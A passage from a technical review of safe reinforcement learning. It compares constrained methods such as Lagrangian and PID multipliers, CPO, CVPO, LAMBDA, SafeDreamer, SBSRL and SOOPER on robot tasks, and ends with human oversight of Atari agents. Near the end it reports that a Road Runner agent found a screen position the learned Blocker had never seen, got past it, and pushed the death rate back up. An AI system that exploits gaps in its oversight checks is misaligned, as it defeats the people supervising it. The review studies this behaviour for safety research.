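By that score, adding the proportional term helped on all four Safety Gym tasks tested, over a wide range of values of $K_I$. Raising $K_I$ alone also shrank the swings, as expected from the spring equation, but high values reduced the return. Cost estimates from a single batch are noisy, which made a very sensitive multiplier jump between extremes. The proportional term kept the cost under control at moderate values of $K_I$, where the robot could still learn its task.

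The derivative term, $K_D\partial$, acts when cost is rising, even if still below the limit. In tests it removed the remaining overshoot and slowed the approach to the limit, which would give a human supervisor more time to step in. The ordinary method may apply no penalty until the policy has crossed the limit. *Proactive Constrained Policy Optimization with Preemptive Penalty* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) addresses the same weakness with a barrier term that grows as the policy approaches the limit.

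Later comparisons disagree about how much PID control helps. In results on four tasks from OmniSafe, a software library of safe reinforcement learning algorithms, PPO-Lagrangian's cost swung widely over 10 million training steps, and the PID version greatly reduced the extremes. However, the plots omit values more than three standard deviations from the mean, which could include the worst violations. *Saute RL* (2022) reports no significant difference between the PID and ordinary Lagrangian methods, even after a lot of tuning. On the Car robot's Goal task, the average cost during training was 13.7 with PID and 16.7 with the ordinary method, but the 99th percentile was 83 with PID and 64 with the ordinary method.

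Tuning may explain part of the disagreement. If a designer scales all rewards up by a factor of 10, the multiplier also has to be 10 times as large, and with the old settings it will adjust too slowly. Stooke and colleagues found that rescaling the cost gradient to match the size of the reward gradient almost removed this sensitivity to reward scale.

### Solving a constrained problem at every update

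CPO avoids the lag by recalculating the penalty from scratch at each update. It extends TRPO, which looks for the best policy within a small KL divergence $\delta$ of the current one. CPO also requires the predicted cost to stay within the limit.

For small updates, straight-line approximations to return and cost are accurate enough to make the problem easy to solve. Let $x$ be the change in the network's weights, $g$ the gradient of the return, $b$ the gradient of the cost, and $c = J_C(\pi_k) - d$ the current policy's excess cost, which is negative if the policy is within the limit. CPO solves

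$$\max_x\; g^\top x \quad \text{subject to} \quad c + b^\top x \le 0, \qquad \tfrac12\, x^\top H x \le \delta ,$$

where the matrix $H$ measures how strongly each change in the weights changes the action probabilities.

Suppose the policy has only two weights, $H$ is the identity matrix and $\delta = 0.01$, so the update can be at most 0.141 long. The return gradient is $(3, 4)$ and the cost gradient is $(0, 20)$, so only the second weight affects cost. If the policy's cost is 1 unsafe step below the limit, the second weight can rise by at most 0.05.

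TRPO ignores cost and would move the weights by $(0.085, 0.113)$, for an expected gain of 0.71, but the cost would rise by 2.3 and exceed the limit. CPO would instead move them by $(0.132, 0.05)$, a step of the same length that uses exactly the remaining margin and has an expected gain of 0.60. A Lagrangian method would move in the same direction as CPO if its multiplier were 0.14. CPO computes that value immediately, while the Lagrangian method has to reach it through a series of violations.

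Sometimes no allowed update can satisfy the limit. If the policy in the example were 5 steps over the limit, the second weight would have to fall by 0.25, which is more than one update allows. CPO then ignores reward and makes the largest allowed update that reduces cost, which cuts the excess from 5 steps to about 2.2. The next update can remove the remaining excess if the gradients stay the same.

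A full round of CPO therefore goes as follows:

1. The current policy collects a batch of episodes, from which the program estimates $g$, $b$, $c$ and $H$.
2. If some allowed update meets the limit, the program picks the one with the highest predicted return. Otherwise it picks the recovery step.
3. The program checks the proposed policy against the batch without the straight-line approximation, and shortens the update until the estimated cost is acceptable.

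Achiam and colleagues compared CPO with a Lagrangian method with the same limit on update size. The agents were a simple moving point, a four-legged robot and a humanoid. In one task they earned reward for running in a wide circle while staying inside a narrower region. CPO brought the constraint value almost directly to its limit and held it there. The Lagrangian method often overshot the limit or overcorrected, but it usually ended with a safe policy.

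In most of these experiments, the measured cost included a safety margin. A separate network predicted the probability that the agent would soon enter an unsafe state, and the program added this probability to the cost. Even without the margin, CPO came close to meeting the limit.

### What CPO's guarantee is worth

Achiam and colleagues also proved how far one CPO update can exceed the limit in the worst case:

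$$J_C(\pi_{k+1}) \;\le\; d + \frac{\sqrt{2\delta}\,\gamma\,\epsilon}{(1-\gamma)^2}.$$

Here the cost is discounted in the same way as reward. The quantity $\epsilon$ looks at how much the new policy's actions change the expected future cost in each state, compared with the old policy's, and takes the largest such change, up or down. With $\delta = 0.01$ and $\gamma = 0.99$,

$$\frac{\sqrt{0.02}\times 0.99}{0.01^2} \approx 1{,}400,$$

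so the excess is at most $1{,}400\,\epsilon$.

If each unsafe step has a cost of 1, the discounted cost can't exceed $1/(1-\gamma) = 100$, even for an agent that is always unsafe. The guarantee is therefore uninformative unless $\epsilon$ is below about 0.07. To limit the excess to 1 unsafe step, $\epsilon$ would have to be below 0.0007 in every state, including states the robot almost never visits. An update that makes the robot swerve toward a hazard in even one rare situation would break this condition.

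Smaller updates would tighten the guarantee only slowly, because the excess scales with the square root of $\delta$. If $\epsilon$ stayed at 0.07, reducing the excess from 98 to 1 would require a $\delta$ nearly 10,000 times smaller. Letting $\epsilon$ change with the policy would help, but training would still become very slow. Shortening the planning horizon has a bigger effect. At $\gamma = 0.9$ the factor is only about 13, but an agent with this discount largely ignores costs more than a few dozen steps away.

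The proof also assumes that the agent knows its costs and advantages exactly. *Cantelli Constrained Policy Optimization* (2026), which extends CPO, notes that its guarantee depends on the discount in the same way and also leaves out errors from estimating costs with a limited number of episodes. Researchers therefore have to judge CPO's safety during training by experiment.

### The Safety Gym comparison

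Ray and colleagues ran the best-known early comparison of the two designs in Safety Gym in 2019. Safety Gym has 18 tasks with constraints, one for each combination of three robots, three jobs and two densities of hazards. The robots, Point, Car and the four-legged Doggo, have to reach goals, press the correct buttons or push a box to a target while avoiding things such as fragile vases and moving obstacles. The team trained each algorithm on every task with three random seeds.

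The table gives averages over all 18 tasks, as fractions of the result for ordinary PPO, which ignores cost.

| Measure | PPO | TRPO | CPO | PPO-Lagrangian | TRPO-Lagrangian |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Final return | 1.0 | 1.094 | 0.784 | 0.24 | 0.331 |
| Final violation | 1.0 | 1.132 | 0.593 | 0.026 | 0.018 |
| Cost rate | 1.0 | 1.004 | 0.646 | 0.245 | 0.265 |

PPO-Lagrangian's final violation was about 97 percent lower than PPO's, but its return was also three quarters lower. CPO kept most of PPO's return, but its final policies had well over half of PPO's violation. Ray and colleagues concluded that CPO's approximations kept it from meeting the limit on nearly all tasks, and that the Lagrangian methods were more reliable. They acknowledged that this contradicted the original CPO experiments, and suggested that the Safety Gym tasks were harder.

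Violation here counts only cost above the limit at the end of training, whereas the cost rate covers all of training and includes the unsafe steps that the limit allows. PPO-Lagrangian's cost rate of 0.245 therefore doesn't mean that it broke the limit a quarter as often as PPO did. In a task where PPO was unsafe on 10 percent of its steps, an agent that stayed exactly at the limit throughout training would have a cost rate of 0.25.

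A policy exactly at the limit of 25 unsafe steps per episode would comply with the constraint, but it would still take 250,000 unsafe steps during the 10 million steps of training for Point and Car, and 2.5 million during the 100 million for Doggo.

The averages also obscure a failure to learn on the Doggo tasks, where PPO-Lagrangian had a low violation of 0.021 but a return of 0.0. Ordinary PPO could teach the Doggo robot to walk, and the Lagrangian methods could handle hazards with the simpler Point robot, but none of the constrained algorithms learned safe walking well. CPO earned about half of PPO's return on Doggo, with slightly higher violation.

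*Exploration and Safety in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Achiam, 2021) describes how the Safety Gym results revealed the limits of CPO, which Achiam had helped to invent, and prompted the work on PID control. But those results came from only three runs per task with hand-tuned settings, and Ray and colleagues cautioned that they might not show each algorithm at its best.

CPO did better in more recent tests. Milosevic and colleagues tested it on eight Safety-Gymnasium tasks, with five runs of 10 million steps and the same cost limit of 25. CPO's average final cost was between 16 and 34 on every task. PPO-Lagrangian's ranged from 13 to 39, so it was no more reliable. The tasks and software differed from those in the earlier tests, and either difference could have changed the ranking.

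### Checking that the next policy is safe

CPO can exceed its limit because the true cost curves upward where its straight-line approximation doesn't. RL-SGF, the algorithm in *Anytime Safe Reinforcement Learning*, adds a term for this curvature. If $V(\theta)$ is the amount by which a policy with weights $\theta$ exceeds the limit, each update $x$ must satisfy

$$\alpha h\,V(\theta) + \nabla V(\theta)^\top x + \frac{1}{2h}\lVert x\rVert^2 \le 0 ,$$

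where $\alpha$ and $h$ are positive constants. The last term grows with the square of the update's length, so larger updates need a larger predicted safety margin. If $h$ is small enough for the term to cover the worst possible curvature, an exact update from a safe policy always leads to another safe policy.

The agent doesn't know $V$ or its gradient exactly, so in practice the guarantee depends on collecting enough episodes. The required number grows with the inverse square of the available margin, so halving the margin quadruples the number of episodes. Being certain that the next policy is safe therefore requires even more fresh data, all of which the current policy has to collect.

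The researchers, at the University of California San Diego, measured safety during training as the share of all policies in a run that they estimated met the limit. They tested two simulated robots that moved among obstacles on a flat surface. One could move in any direction, and the other had to steer like a wheeled vehicle.

| Method | Safe policies, free movement | Safe policies, steering |
|---|---|---|
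| Lagrangian, $\lambda$ starts at 0 | 26.68% | 2.17% |
| Lagrangian, $\lambda$ starts at 4 | 85.37% | 83.28% |
| CPO | 99.88% | 99.72% |
| RL-SGF | 99.96% | 99.83% |

The starting value of the multiplier made a large difference, as expected from the calculation for the Car robot. The difference in safety between CPO and RL-SGF was very small. The freely moving robot went through 1,500 policies per run, so 99.88 percent safe means about two unsafe policies per run, and 99.96 percent means fewer than one. RL-SGF earned a higher return than CPO, especially with the steering robot.

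Both advantages over the Lagrangian method came in an easy setting. The freely moving robot began with a policy designed to steer away from the obstacles, and had to learn a route across a small map. It collected 100 episodes of about 50 steps before each update and took roughly 7.5 million steps in all.

The standard for "safe" was also weak. By the researchers' formula, meeting the constraint guaranteed only a better than even chance of completing an episode without a collision. For the steering robot, they loosened the constraint so much that meeting it guaranteed nothing about collisions. A high share of safe policies shows that an algorithm keeps to the limit it is given, but that limit may be far from what a person would call safe.

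### Starting outside the limit

Guarantees that begin with a safe policy are of little use for a randomly initialized network, which may break the limit from the outset. Sun, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Feasible Constraint Policy Optimization for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, address this case with an algorithm called FCPO. They replace the strict constraint with a penalty

$$\sigma\,\max(0,\; \text{predicted cost} - d),$$

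which is zero within the limit and rises in a straight line above it. Unlike CPO's constrained problem, this one always has a solution, so the algorithm needs no separate recovery step. If the constant $\sigma$ is at least as large as the ideal Lagrange multiplier, the penalty doesn't change which policy is best.

Sun and colleagues aim for safety during training. They prove that, from any starting policy, an idealized version of their algorithm never increases the violation, and that once a policy meets the limit, all later ones do too. This guarantee is stronger than CPO's, but it requires exact advantages, a large enough $\sigma$, and very small updates. The practical version makes larger updates, limited by KL divergence as in CPO, so the theory again allows some violation in the worst case.

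A violation that never increases can still add up to a lot of harm, because the theorem doesn't limit how long the policy can take to become safe. Suppose the Car starts with 60 unsafe steps per episode and needs 200 updates to reach 25. Its violation may fall at every update, as the theorem guarantees, while the Car takes more than 100,000 unsafe steps above the limit.

### Approaching the limit slowly

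Milosevic and colleagues aim only to make the deployed policy safe. Their algorithm, Central Path Proximal Policy Optimization (C3PO), adds a penalty to PPO's objective when an update would use more than a small fraction of the remaining cost budget, 5 percent in their experiments. A policy with a cost of 5 and a limit of 25 has a budget of 20, so an update can raise its predicted cost by 1 without a penalty. If it does, the next update can add 0.95, and after 14 such updates about half of the budget remains. If the policy is already over the limit, the penalty immediately pushes it back toward the limit.

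This caution is meant to improve the final policy. A policy that reaches the limit early can get stuck there with a poor way of doing the task, because most changes that would improve it also raise the cost for a while. Staying away from the limit leaves more room to find a good approach before reaching it.

The main results therefore describe the final policies. The table shows on how many of the eight tasks each algorithm's average final cost was below 25.

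| Algorithm | Tasks within the limit | Highest final cost |
|---|---|---|
| C3PO | 6 | 53.4 |
| PPO with a PID multiplier | 5 | 33.3 |
| PPO-Lagrangian | 4 | 39.2 |
| CPO | 3 | 33.5 |

These counts exaggerate the differences. CPO missed the limit by less than one unsafe step on two tasks, and many of the averages varied by 5 to 10 steps or more between runs. C3PO met the limit most often but also exceeded it by the most, on a task in which the Car presses buttons. The PID method was the only constrained algorithm to meet the limit on that task, but its return was negative, so it had hardly learned to press the buttons.

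C3PO allows unsafe policies during training, but Milosevic and colleagues report that most of its policies were within the limit. They argue from this that caution during training need not reduce the final return. The result is encouraging for safety during training, but they support it only with example training curves and do not report the total number of unsafe steps.

### Collecting more data only when reward and safety conflict

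These algorithms normally collect a fixed amount of data before each update. *Enhancing Efficiency of Safe Reinforcement Learning via Sample Manipulation* (Gu, Shi and colleagues, 2024) introduces ESPO, an algorithm that varies the amount. ESPO compares the update direction that would increase reward with the one that would reduce cost. If the angle between them is more than 90 degrees, improving reward tends to worsen cost and vice versa, so the agent collects a larger batch to find a good compromise. If the directions agree, a smaller batch is enough.

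ESPO also changes its objective according to the current cost. Well above the limit it only reduces cost, and well below it only increases reward. In a band around the limit it does both, and if the two update directions conflict, it first removes from each the part that works against the other. As a result, it switches back and forth less than CRPO, an earlier algorithm that alternates between increasing reward and reducing cost. In one comparison, ESPO used 99.4 percent of its updates to improve reward in or below the band, compared with 35.6 percent for CRPO.

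That figure describes behavior during training, but it isn't the share of policies that were safe, because the band extends above the limit. The main theorem addresses safety at deployment by bounding the expected cost of the final policy the algorithm returns. The proof covers problems with finitely many states and actions and doesn't extend to neural networks.

Gu and colleagues report that ESPO needed 25 to 29 percent fewer samples than the algorithms they compared it with. For a Car robot that stays exactly at its limit, cutting 10 million training steps by that much would avoid 62,500 to 72,500 unsafe steps, but the robot would still take at least 177,500.

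## Safe learning from fewer interactions

On-policy methods with a cost limit still need millions of steps, some of which will be unsafe. An agent can learn from fewer real steps if it reuses old data, practices inside a learned model, or starts from a policy that is already cautious. Each approach replaces some real experience with an estimate, and becomes unsafe when that estimate understates the danger.

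### Reusing old data

*Off-Policy Safe Reinforcement Learning with Constrained Optimistic Exploration* (2026) explains that most safe reinforcement learning is on-policy because each update changes the same policy that collected the data, so the update can enforce the cost limit directly. It also notes that off-policy methods have been studied less. PPO-Lagrangian, an on-policy method, compares the average cost of its latest episodes with the limit. It can't use old episodes for this comparison because they show how often earlier policies, rather than the current one, entered hazards.

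An off-policy method instead relies on a cost critic, a network $Q_c(s,a)$ that predicts the future cost of taking action $a$ in state $s$ and following the current policy from then on. If a stored step had cost $c$ and led to state $s'$, the critic learns to match the target

$$c + \gamma\, Q_c(s', a'),$$

where $a'$ is an action that the current policy would choose in $s'$. The stored step supplies only the environment's response, so the target needs no importance ratios. The rest of it is the critic's own prediction, which may be wrong.

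Liu, Cen and colleagues (2022), in *Constrained Variational Policy Optimization for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, built an algorithm called CVPO around two such critics, one for reward and one for cost. Each update has two steps, named after the expectation-maximization algorithm in statistics:

1. In the E-step, the program draws 300 stored steps from the replay buffer and samples several actions from the current policy in each state. It then calculates how best to redistribute probability among those actions without exceeding the cost limit or moving too far from the current policy.
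2. In the M-step, the program trains the policy network to reproduce the new probabilities. This is ordinary supervised learning, with a limit on the KL divergence from the old policy.

The solution to the E-step is

$$q(a \mid s) \;\propto\; \pi(a \mid s)\,\exp\!\left(\frac{Q_r(s,a) - \lambda\, Q_c(s,a)}{\eta}\right).$$

The new probability $q$ is higher for actions with a high predicted return $Q_r$ and a low predicted cost. The multiplier $\lambda$ sets the penalty for cost, and $\eta$ keeps the probabilities from changing too much. The program finds both by solving a small optimization problem from scratch at every update, so the penalty doesn't lag behind the cost as it does in the Lagrangian method.

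CVPO first converts the limit for an episode into a limit on discounted future cost, assuming every step is equally likely to be unsafe. With $\gamma = 0.99$, the Car robot's limit of 25 unsafe steps in 1,000 becomes 2.5. Suppose in some state the Car can take a shortcut with a return of 10 and a cost of 10, or a detour with a return of 8 and no cost, and it currently chooses each half the time. To keep the average cost within 2.5, it can take the shortcut at most 25 percent of the time. If $\eta = 2$, the E-step reduces the shortcut's probability to 25 percent with $\lambda = 0.42$.

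CVPO's guarantee against bad updates resembles CPO's and is about as loose. With the settings used earlier for CPO, the worst-case excess cost is about $1{,}500$ times the largest change in expected cost in any state, compared with $1{,}400$ for CPO. Liu and colleagues also prove that if an M-step goes wrong, the next E-step can still find a safe target, as long as the policy was safe before the bad update and the M-step changes the policy less than an E-step is allowed to. The proof assumes that the critics' predictions are correct.

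### What "1,000 times" measures

Liu and colleagues report that CVPO is up to 1,000 times more sample-efficient than on-policy baselines. They define sample efficiency in safe reinforcement learning as reaching a given reward with both few steps and little cost, and the figure refers to cost rather than steps. It comes from a graph of reward against total cost, on which CVPO incurred 100 to 1,000 times less cost than the baselines for the same reward. CVPO also needed far fewer steps, but they give no ratio. A thousandfold reduction in cost could come, for example, from 50 times fewer steps and 20 times less cost per step.

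Total cost is the more useful measure of safety during training, so the result is relevant even though the wording is misleading. But the five tasks, in which Point and Car robots circled, drove to goals or pressed buttons, were easier than the originals in Safety Gym. To save computing time, Liu and colleagues shortened the episodes. In the goal tasks they also fixed the positions of the goals and obstacles, so a robot could partly memorize the layout. They say CVPO also works in the original environments, but may need different settings and much longer training.

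The same experiments show that reusing data doesn't by itself make an agent safe. Liu and colleagues added PID-controlled multipliers to SAC and two other off-policy algorithms. Late in training, these algorithms kept to the limit less well than the on-policy methods, while CVPO kept to it better than most.

### When the cost estimate is too low

A policy that favors actions with low estimated cost will tend to choose those whose cost the critic has underestimated. Suppose ten actions all have a true cost of 5, and the critic's errors are independent with a standard deviation of 1. The lowest of the ten estimates will then be about 3.5 on average.

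These errors also accumulate, because each estimate becomes part of the target for earlier states. If every target is too low by 0.02, the total error approaches $0.02/(1-\gamma)$. At $\gamma = 0.99$ that is 2, most of the Car's limit of 2.5. *Off-Policy Primal-Dual Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2024) argues that this accumulation is worse for off-policy methods, whose stored data may not match what the current policy does. In its experiments, SAC-Lagrangian severely underestimated cost and kept to the limit poorly. The same problem may explain why SAC-Lagrangian stayed so far above the limit in the Freiburg study.

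In the shortcut example, the effect on safety is easy to calculate:

| Critic's estimate of the shortcut's cost | Probability of taking the shortcut | True expected cost (limit 2.5) |
|---|---|---|
| 10 (correct) | 25% | 2.5 |
| 5 | 50% | 5.0 |
| 2.5 or less | 73% | 7.3 |

The constraint appears to hold in every row because the program checks it with the critic's estimate. In the last row, the multiplier falls to zero and the agent behaves as if there were no limit.

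Errors in the reward critic are less dangerous than errors in the cost critic. *Don't Trade Off Safety* (2025) points out that reward errors do no harm as long as the critic still ranks the actions correctly. Adding 5 to every predicted return doesn't change which action looks best, but subtracting 5 from every predicted cost can make an unsafe policy appear to meet the limit.

Both of these papers therefore train several cost critics and use an upper confidence bound, which is the average of the critics' estimates plus a multiple of their standard deviation. If five critics predict costs of 1.5, 2, 2, 2.5 and 3, the average is 2.2, which is within the limit of 2.5. Adding one standard deviation gives 2.7, which is over the limit, so the agent has to be more careful. The agent may also reject policies that are safe.

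*Controlling Underestimation Bias in Constrained Reinforcement Learning for Safe Exploration* (2026) attributes many of the violations during training to underestimated costs. Its method, MICE, stores unsafe states the agent has visited and adds an extra cost to states that resemble them, much as Lipton's method keeps a separate memory of disasters. MICE significantly reduced violations while performing about as well as other methods. The original version is on-policy, so fresh data doesn't fully prevent underestimation either.

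### Making the mistakes inside a model

An agent with a world model can have most of its accidents in simulated episodes that the model generates. An early example with a cost limit is LAMBDA, from *Constrained Policy Optimization via Bayesian World Models* (As, Usmanova and colleagues, 2022). It learns from camera images as follows:

1. The agent acts for an episode and stores the data. The first data usually comes from a random policy.
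2. The program trains a world model to predict what the robot will see and how much reward and cost it will receive. Many models would fit the limited data about equally well, so the program keeps a probability distribution over the model's weights.
3. It samples several models, such as five, and runs the policy in each. It uses the highest predicted return, to encourage exploration, and the highest predicted cost, to encourage caution.
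4. A version of the Lagrangian method updates the policy to improve these predictions.

If five sampled models predict costs of 12, 15, 18, 22 and 31 for the same policy, the average is 19.6, which is below the Car's limit of 25. LAMBDA uses the highest prediction, 31, so it raises the penalty.

LAMBDA trained for 1 to 2 million steps on each of six Safety Gym tasks, while the on-policy baselines trained for 10 million, or 100 million with the four-legged Doggo robot. For each real episode of 1,000 steps, LAMBDA's policy and critics learned from about 12 million simulated steps. LAMBDA was the only method whose final policies met the safety limit on all six tasks, although it failed to learn one of them, pushing a box to a target.

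During training, LAMBDA's cost rate was similar to the baselines'. Because its runs were much shorter, total harm probably fell by about the same proportion as the number of steps. In their conclusion, As and colleagues leave open how to satisfy the constraint during learning as well as at the end. They suggest giving the model information in advance about which states are costly, so that the agent doesn't have to learn this by entering them.

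*SafeDreamer* (Huang, Ji and colleagues, 2023) used a newer world model and added planning. Before each real action, one version of SafeDreamer simulates many possible action sequences and estimates the cost of each. If enough sequences meet the cost limit, it searches among them for the highest return. Otherwise it searches for the lowest cost. The limit covers a whole episode, so this version scales up the predicted cost of each short plan to the length of an episode. For example, one unsafe step in a 15-step plan counts as about 67 unsafe steps in a 1,000-step episode, far above a limit of 25.

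Another version of SafeDreamer trains the policy inside the model, as LAMBDA does, which makes choosing each action faster. After 2 million steps on five camera-based tasks, its cost was 94.3 percent lower than LAMBDA's, with similar reward. Huang and colleagues measured this in separate test episodes and describe it as nearly zero cost in final performance. They also say that SafeDreamer behaved safely from the beginning of training. But it had no prior knowledge of the hazards, and a model can't predict the cost of something that is neither in its data nor built in by its designers.

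### Requiring every sampled model to be safe

*Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning* presents an algorithm, SBSRL, that aims to keep every policy within the limit, including the first. Before each episode, it looks for the policy with the highest predicted return that satisfies

$$J_c(\pi, f^m) \;\le\; d - \Delta \qquad \text{for every sampled model } f^1, \dots, f^M .$$

Here $J_c(\pi, f^m)$ is the expected cost of policy $\pi$ if model $f^m$ is correct, and $\Delta$ is a safety margin. Requiring every sample to pass is much the same as checking the highest predicted cost, as LAMBDA does. The main differences are that SBSRL adds the margin and needs enough prior knowledge to identify at least one safe policy before training begins.

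SBSRL also explores differently, by requiring each policy to visit states where the model is uncertain enough for the agent to learn something. If the policy with the highest predicted return already does this, the requirement has no effect. When no safe policy can satisfy the requirement, the algorithm stops exploring.

The researchers, at ETH Zurich, prove that with high probability every policy stays within the limit. The proof applies when Gaussian processes, a statistical method for estimating unknown functions, represent the dynamics. It requires at least one sampled model to be close to the truth everywhere, since a policy that is safe in that model, with the margin, is also safe in reality. Getting one such model can take many samples. Suppose that a random sample has a 10 percent chance of being close enough in any one state variable. With one variable, 29 samples give a 95 percent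 chance that at least one is close. With four variables, it takes about 30,000 samples to have the same chance that at least one is close in all four. The researchers used 30 samples and found that this was enough in practice.

On two simulated tasks, swinging up a pendulum and swinging up a pole on a cart, SBSRL had no violations in five runs with two of its three sampling methods. The third method led to very small violations on the cart task. A version that checked only the average model broke the limit on both tasks.

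The researchers also trained a remote-controlled race car to drive around tires to a goal, with the policy choosing 60 actions per second. Gaussian processes become too slow for a problem of this size, so the researchers used five neural networks instead. They first trained the networks on 25,000 real steps recorded with a safe but mediocre policy, then let the car learn for 75 episodes, repeating the experiment three times. The safety limit applied to the kinetic energy lost in collisions and allowed minor contact with the tires. The average energy lost stayed within this limit throughout, and the car earned a higher reward than it had with the initial policy.

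### When all the models are wrong in the same way

The race car had no formal guarantee, because nothing ensures that any of the five neural networks is close to the truth. Networks trained on the same data can easily share an error. If each network had an independent 20 percent chance of missing a danger, all five would miss it about 0.03 percent of the time, but if they always missed it together, the chance would be 20 percent.

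Suppose that every recorded lap took place on a dry floor, and the car then reaches a wet patch. The networks were trained without examples of reduced grip, so all five may predict that the car will turn normally. Checking the policy in each of them would then miss the error. Their agreement also makes the prediction look certain, so nothing prompts the algorithm to slow the car or collect more data there, and the error may go undetected until a collision.

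Adding more networks won't help if they all train on the same dry laps. The set of models has to include conditions missing from the data. Domain randomization of the floor's grip is one way to add them, but someone has to anticipate the problem first. Cost critics can also share errors, and an upper confidence bound offers no protection when they are all wrong in the same way.

### Starting from a cautious policy

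A designer may have a policy that is safe but slow or clumsy. It might come from an imperfect simulator or from recorded data. Simply continuing to train this prior policy on the real machine could make it unsafe. Wendl, As and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Exploration via Policy Priors*, use it both as the starting point for learning and as a fallback. Their algorithm, SOOPER, keeps a running total of the cost in each episode and allows the learned policy's next action only if

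$$\text{cost so far} + \text{cautious estimate of remaining cost} < d .$$

The second term assumes that the agent takes the proposed action and then follows the prior policy for the rest of the episode. It includes a penalty for uncertainty in the model. If the total reaches the limit, the prior policy chooses the action instead.

Suppose the cost limit is 25 and the agent has already incurred a cost of 10 (ignoring the discount). The model predicts a remaining cost of 9, and the uncertainty penalty is 4. The total is 23, so the learned policy may act. If the agent had already incurred 14, the total would be 27 and the prior policy would take over. If later data reduces the penalty to 1, the total in this second case falls to 24 and the learned policy can continue. The agent therefore needs the prior policy less often as its model improves.

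The learned policy trains in simulated episodes inside the model. When the rule would switch to the prior policy, the simulated episode ends, and the agent receives a cautious estimate of the reward the prior policy would have earned from there. It can beat that estimate only by earning more without triggering the switch. A bonus for visiting uncertain states encourages it to collect data that may show more actions are safe. When Wendl and colleagues removed the early endings, the agent still incurred high costs on two tasks, because it got no signal that it was relying on the prior policy.

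Wendl and colleagues prove that, with high probability, the expected discounted cost stays within the limit in every episode. They assume that the true dynamics lie within the model's stated uncertainty, that the prior policy meets the limit under every initially plausible model, and that the prior policy's expected cost from any state is no higher than that of the best safe policy.

The last assumption is hard to meet, because the learned policy may reach situations the prior policy never encountered. Suppose the prior policy has only driven slowly, while the learned policy approaches the tires at full speed. Handing control back is safe only if the prior policy can still brake or steer away. The cautious estimate should reveal the problem in time, but if the model is wrong about braking at high speed, the prior policy may take over too late.

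Wendl and colleagues tested SOOPER on the same kind of race car. In five runs with a prior policy from a simulator, it roughly doubled that policy's reward and met the constraint throughout learning. They repeated the experiment with a prior policy trained on 25,000 real steps, or about ten minutes of driving, and SOOPER again improved the reward and met the constraint.

Wendl and colleagues showed how much the prior policy contributes to learning in a simulated navigation task, where they halved the radius of the goal to make it harder to find. An agent that learned its own policy from scratch, and used the prior policy only as a fallback, did not master the task in 200 episodes. Starting from the prior policy solved this problem. Another agent started from the prior policy, as SOOPER does, but used a simple braking rule as its fallback. It met the limit and learned more slowly than SOOPER.

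### Comparing violations during training

The reported results look much better for methods that begin with prior knowledge:

| Method | Starting point | Reported safety |
|---|---|---|
| CVPO | Untrained policy | 100 to 1,000 times less total cost than on-policy methods for the same reward |
| LAMBDA | Random policy | Cost rate during training similar to on-policy methods, over far fewer steps |
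| SafeDreamer | No prior knowledge of the task | Nearly zero cost at the end of training |
| SBSRL, race car | 25,000 recorded steps | Average cost within the limit throughout |
| SOOPER, race car | Policy from a simulator or 25,000 recorded steps | Average cost within the limit throughout |

The last column mixes several measures, and the tasks and limits differ. Even a method that meets the limit throughout may take some unsafe steps.

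A larger problem is that the last two methods begin after someone has collected data or built a simulator. In one simulated experiment, Wendl and colleagues trained the prior policy on 2 million recorded steps, as many as SafeDreamer used for its whole training. A Car robot that collected that much data while exactly at its safety limit would take 50,000 unsafe steps. LAMBDA, learning from scratch for 1 million steps at the same rate of unsafe steps, would take 25,000. In SBSRL's simulated tests, the policy that collected the initial data could be unsafe.

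Whether to count those steps depends on where the data came from. Recordings of human drivers who would have made the trips anyway add no new risk, whereas sending out a robot to collect data does. A simulator avoids this risk, but building one and judging how inaccurate it might be both require good knowledge of the machine.

The fairest comparisons give every method the same prior knowledge. Wendl and colleagues did this on five simulated tasks where the real dynamics differed from those used to train the prior policy. SOOPER stayed within the limit on all five, but the other methods did not always. The ETH researchers compared SBSRL with SOOPER and with MBPO, a model-based method that ignores model uncertainty when judging safety. All three started from the same recorded data, and the researchers ran SBSRL 25 times on each task. SBSRL stayed within the limit in every episode and earned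 more reward than the safe alternatives, while MBPO broke the limit on some tasks. On the real race car, a version of SBSRL that used only the average cost prediction incurred higher costs than the full version, despite learning from the same recordings. The recorded data therefore doesn't explain all of the safety, and allowing for errors in the model also helped.

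## Overriding unsafe actions while the policy is still learning

Another way to protect the environment is to leave the learning algorithm unchanged and check each action before the agent takes it, overriding any that are unsafe. If this check never failed, an agent could train for 10 million steps without doing harm. But real checks depend on people or models that make mistakes, and overriding actions also changes what the agent learns.

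Each step of training goes as follows:

1. The policy proposes an action.
2. The check accepts the action or replaces it with a safer one.
3. The environment responds to the action that got through.
4. The learner receives the new state and the reward, often with a penalty if the check stepped in, and updates the policy as usual.

SOOPER's switch to its prior policy is one such check. The simplest is a person with a hand on the controls.

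### A person who can block actions

Saunders and colleagues tested human oversight in 2017 on three Atari games. They defined a catastrophe as entering a forbidden zone in Pong, shooting the agent's own barriers in Space Invaders, or losing a life on the first level of Road Runner. For the first 4.5 hours of training, a researcher watched every frame of a slowed-down game, blocked catastrophic actions and penalized the agent for proposing them. A neural network called the Blocker then learned to imitate those decisions and took over for another 12 to 24 hours at full speed. The researchers set it to block some safe actions rather than miss a catastrophe.

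Agents trained without oversight caused more than 10,000 catastrophes in each game, while those trained with it caused none in Pong or Space Invaders and still learned to play well. The Pong Blocker also stopped agents it had not been trained on, including one that had previously been rewarded for entering the forbidden zone.

Road Runner was harder because the character can die in many ways. Oversight cut the death rate from one in 200 frames to one in 10,000, but a run of 16 million frames would still include about 1,600 deaths at that rate. The agent could collect more points by dying at the right moment and repeating the first level, so it had an incentive to get past the Blocker. An early Blocker stopped the usual way of doing this. After 16 million frames, the agent discovered that it could wait for its pursuer in the top right corner of the screen, a position unlike those in the Blocker's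 training data, and the death rate rose almost to the level without oversight. Correcting mistakes in the human labels took 20 minutes and reduced the death rate by a factor of 20.

An agent learning by trial and error will tend to find a gap in a check if exploiting it brings reward, and longer training gives the agent more time to find one. The experiments also favored human oversight, because a person could avert every catastrophe at the last moment. Losing a point in Pong, by contrast, often results from a mistake made hundreds of frames earlier.

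### How much labor oversight takes

If a person has to watch all of training, the labor is the number of steps multiplied by the time needed to judge each one. In Pong, a judgment took 0.8 seconds on average. At that speed, overseeing the Car robot for 10 million steps would take about 2,200 hours, or 278 eight-hour working days. A method that learned the task in 1 million steps would need 28 days of oversight.

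An imitator such as the Blocker shortens the work, because the person can stop once it has enough examples. Saunders and colleagues estimate the time as

$$C = t_{\text{human}} \times \rho \times N_{\text{cat}},$$

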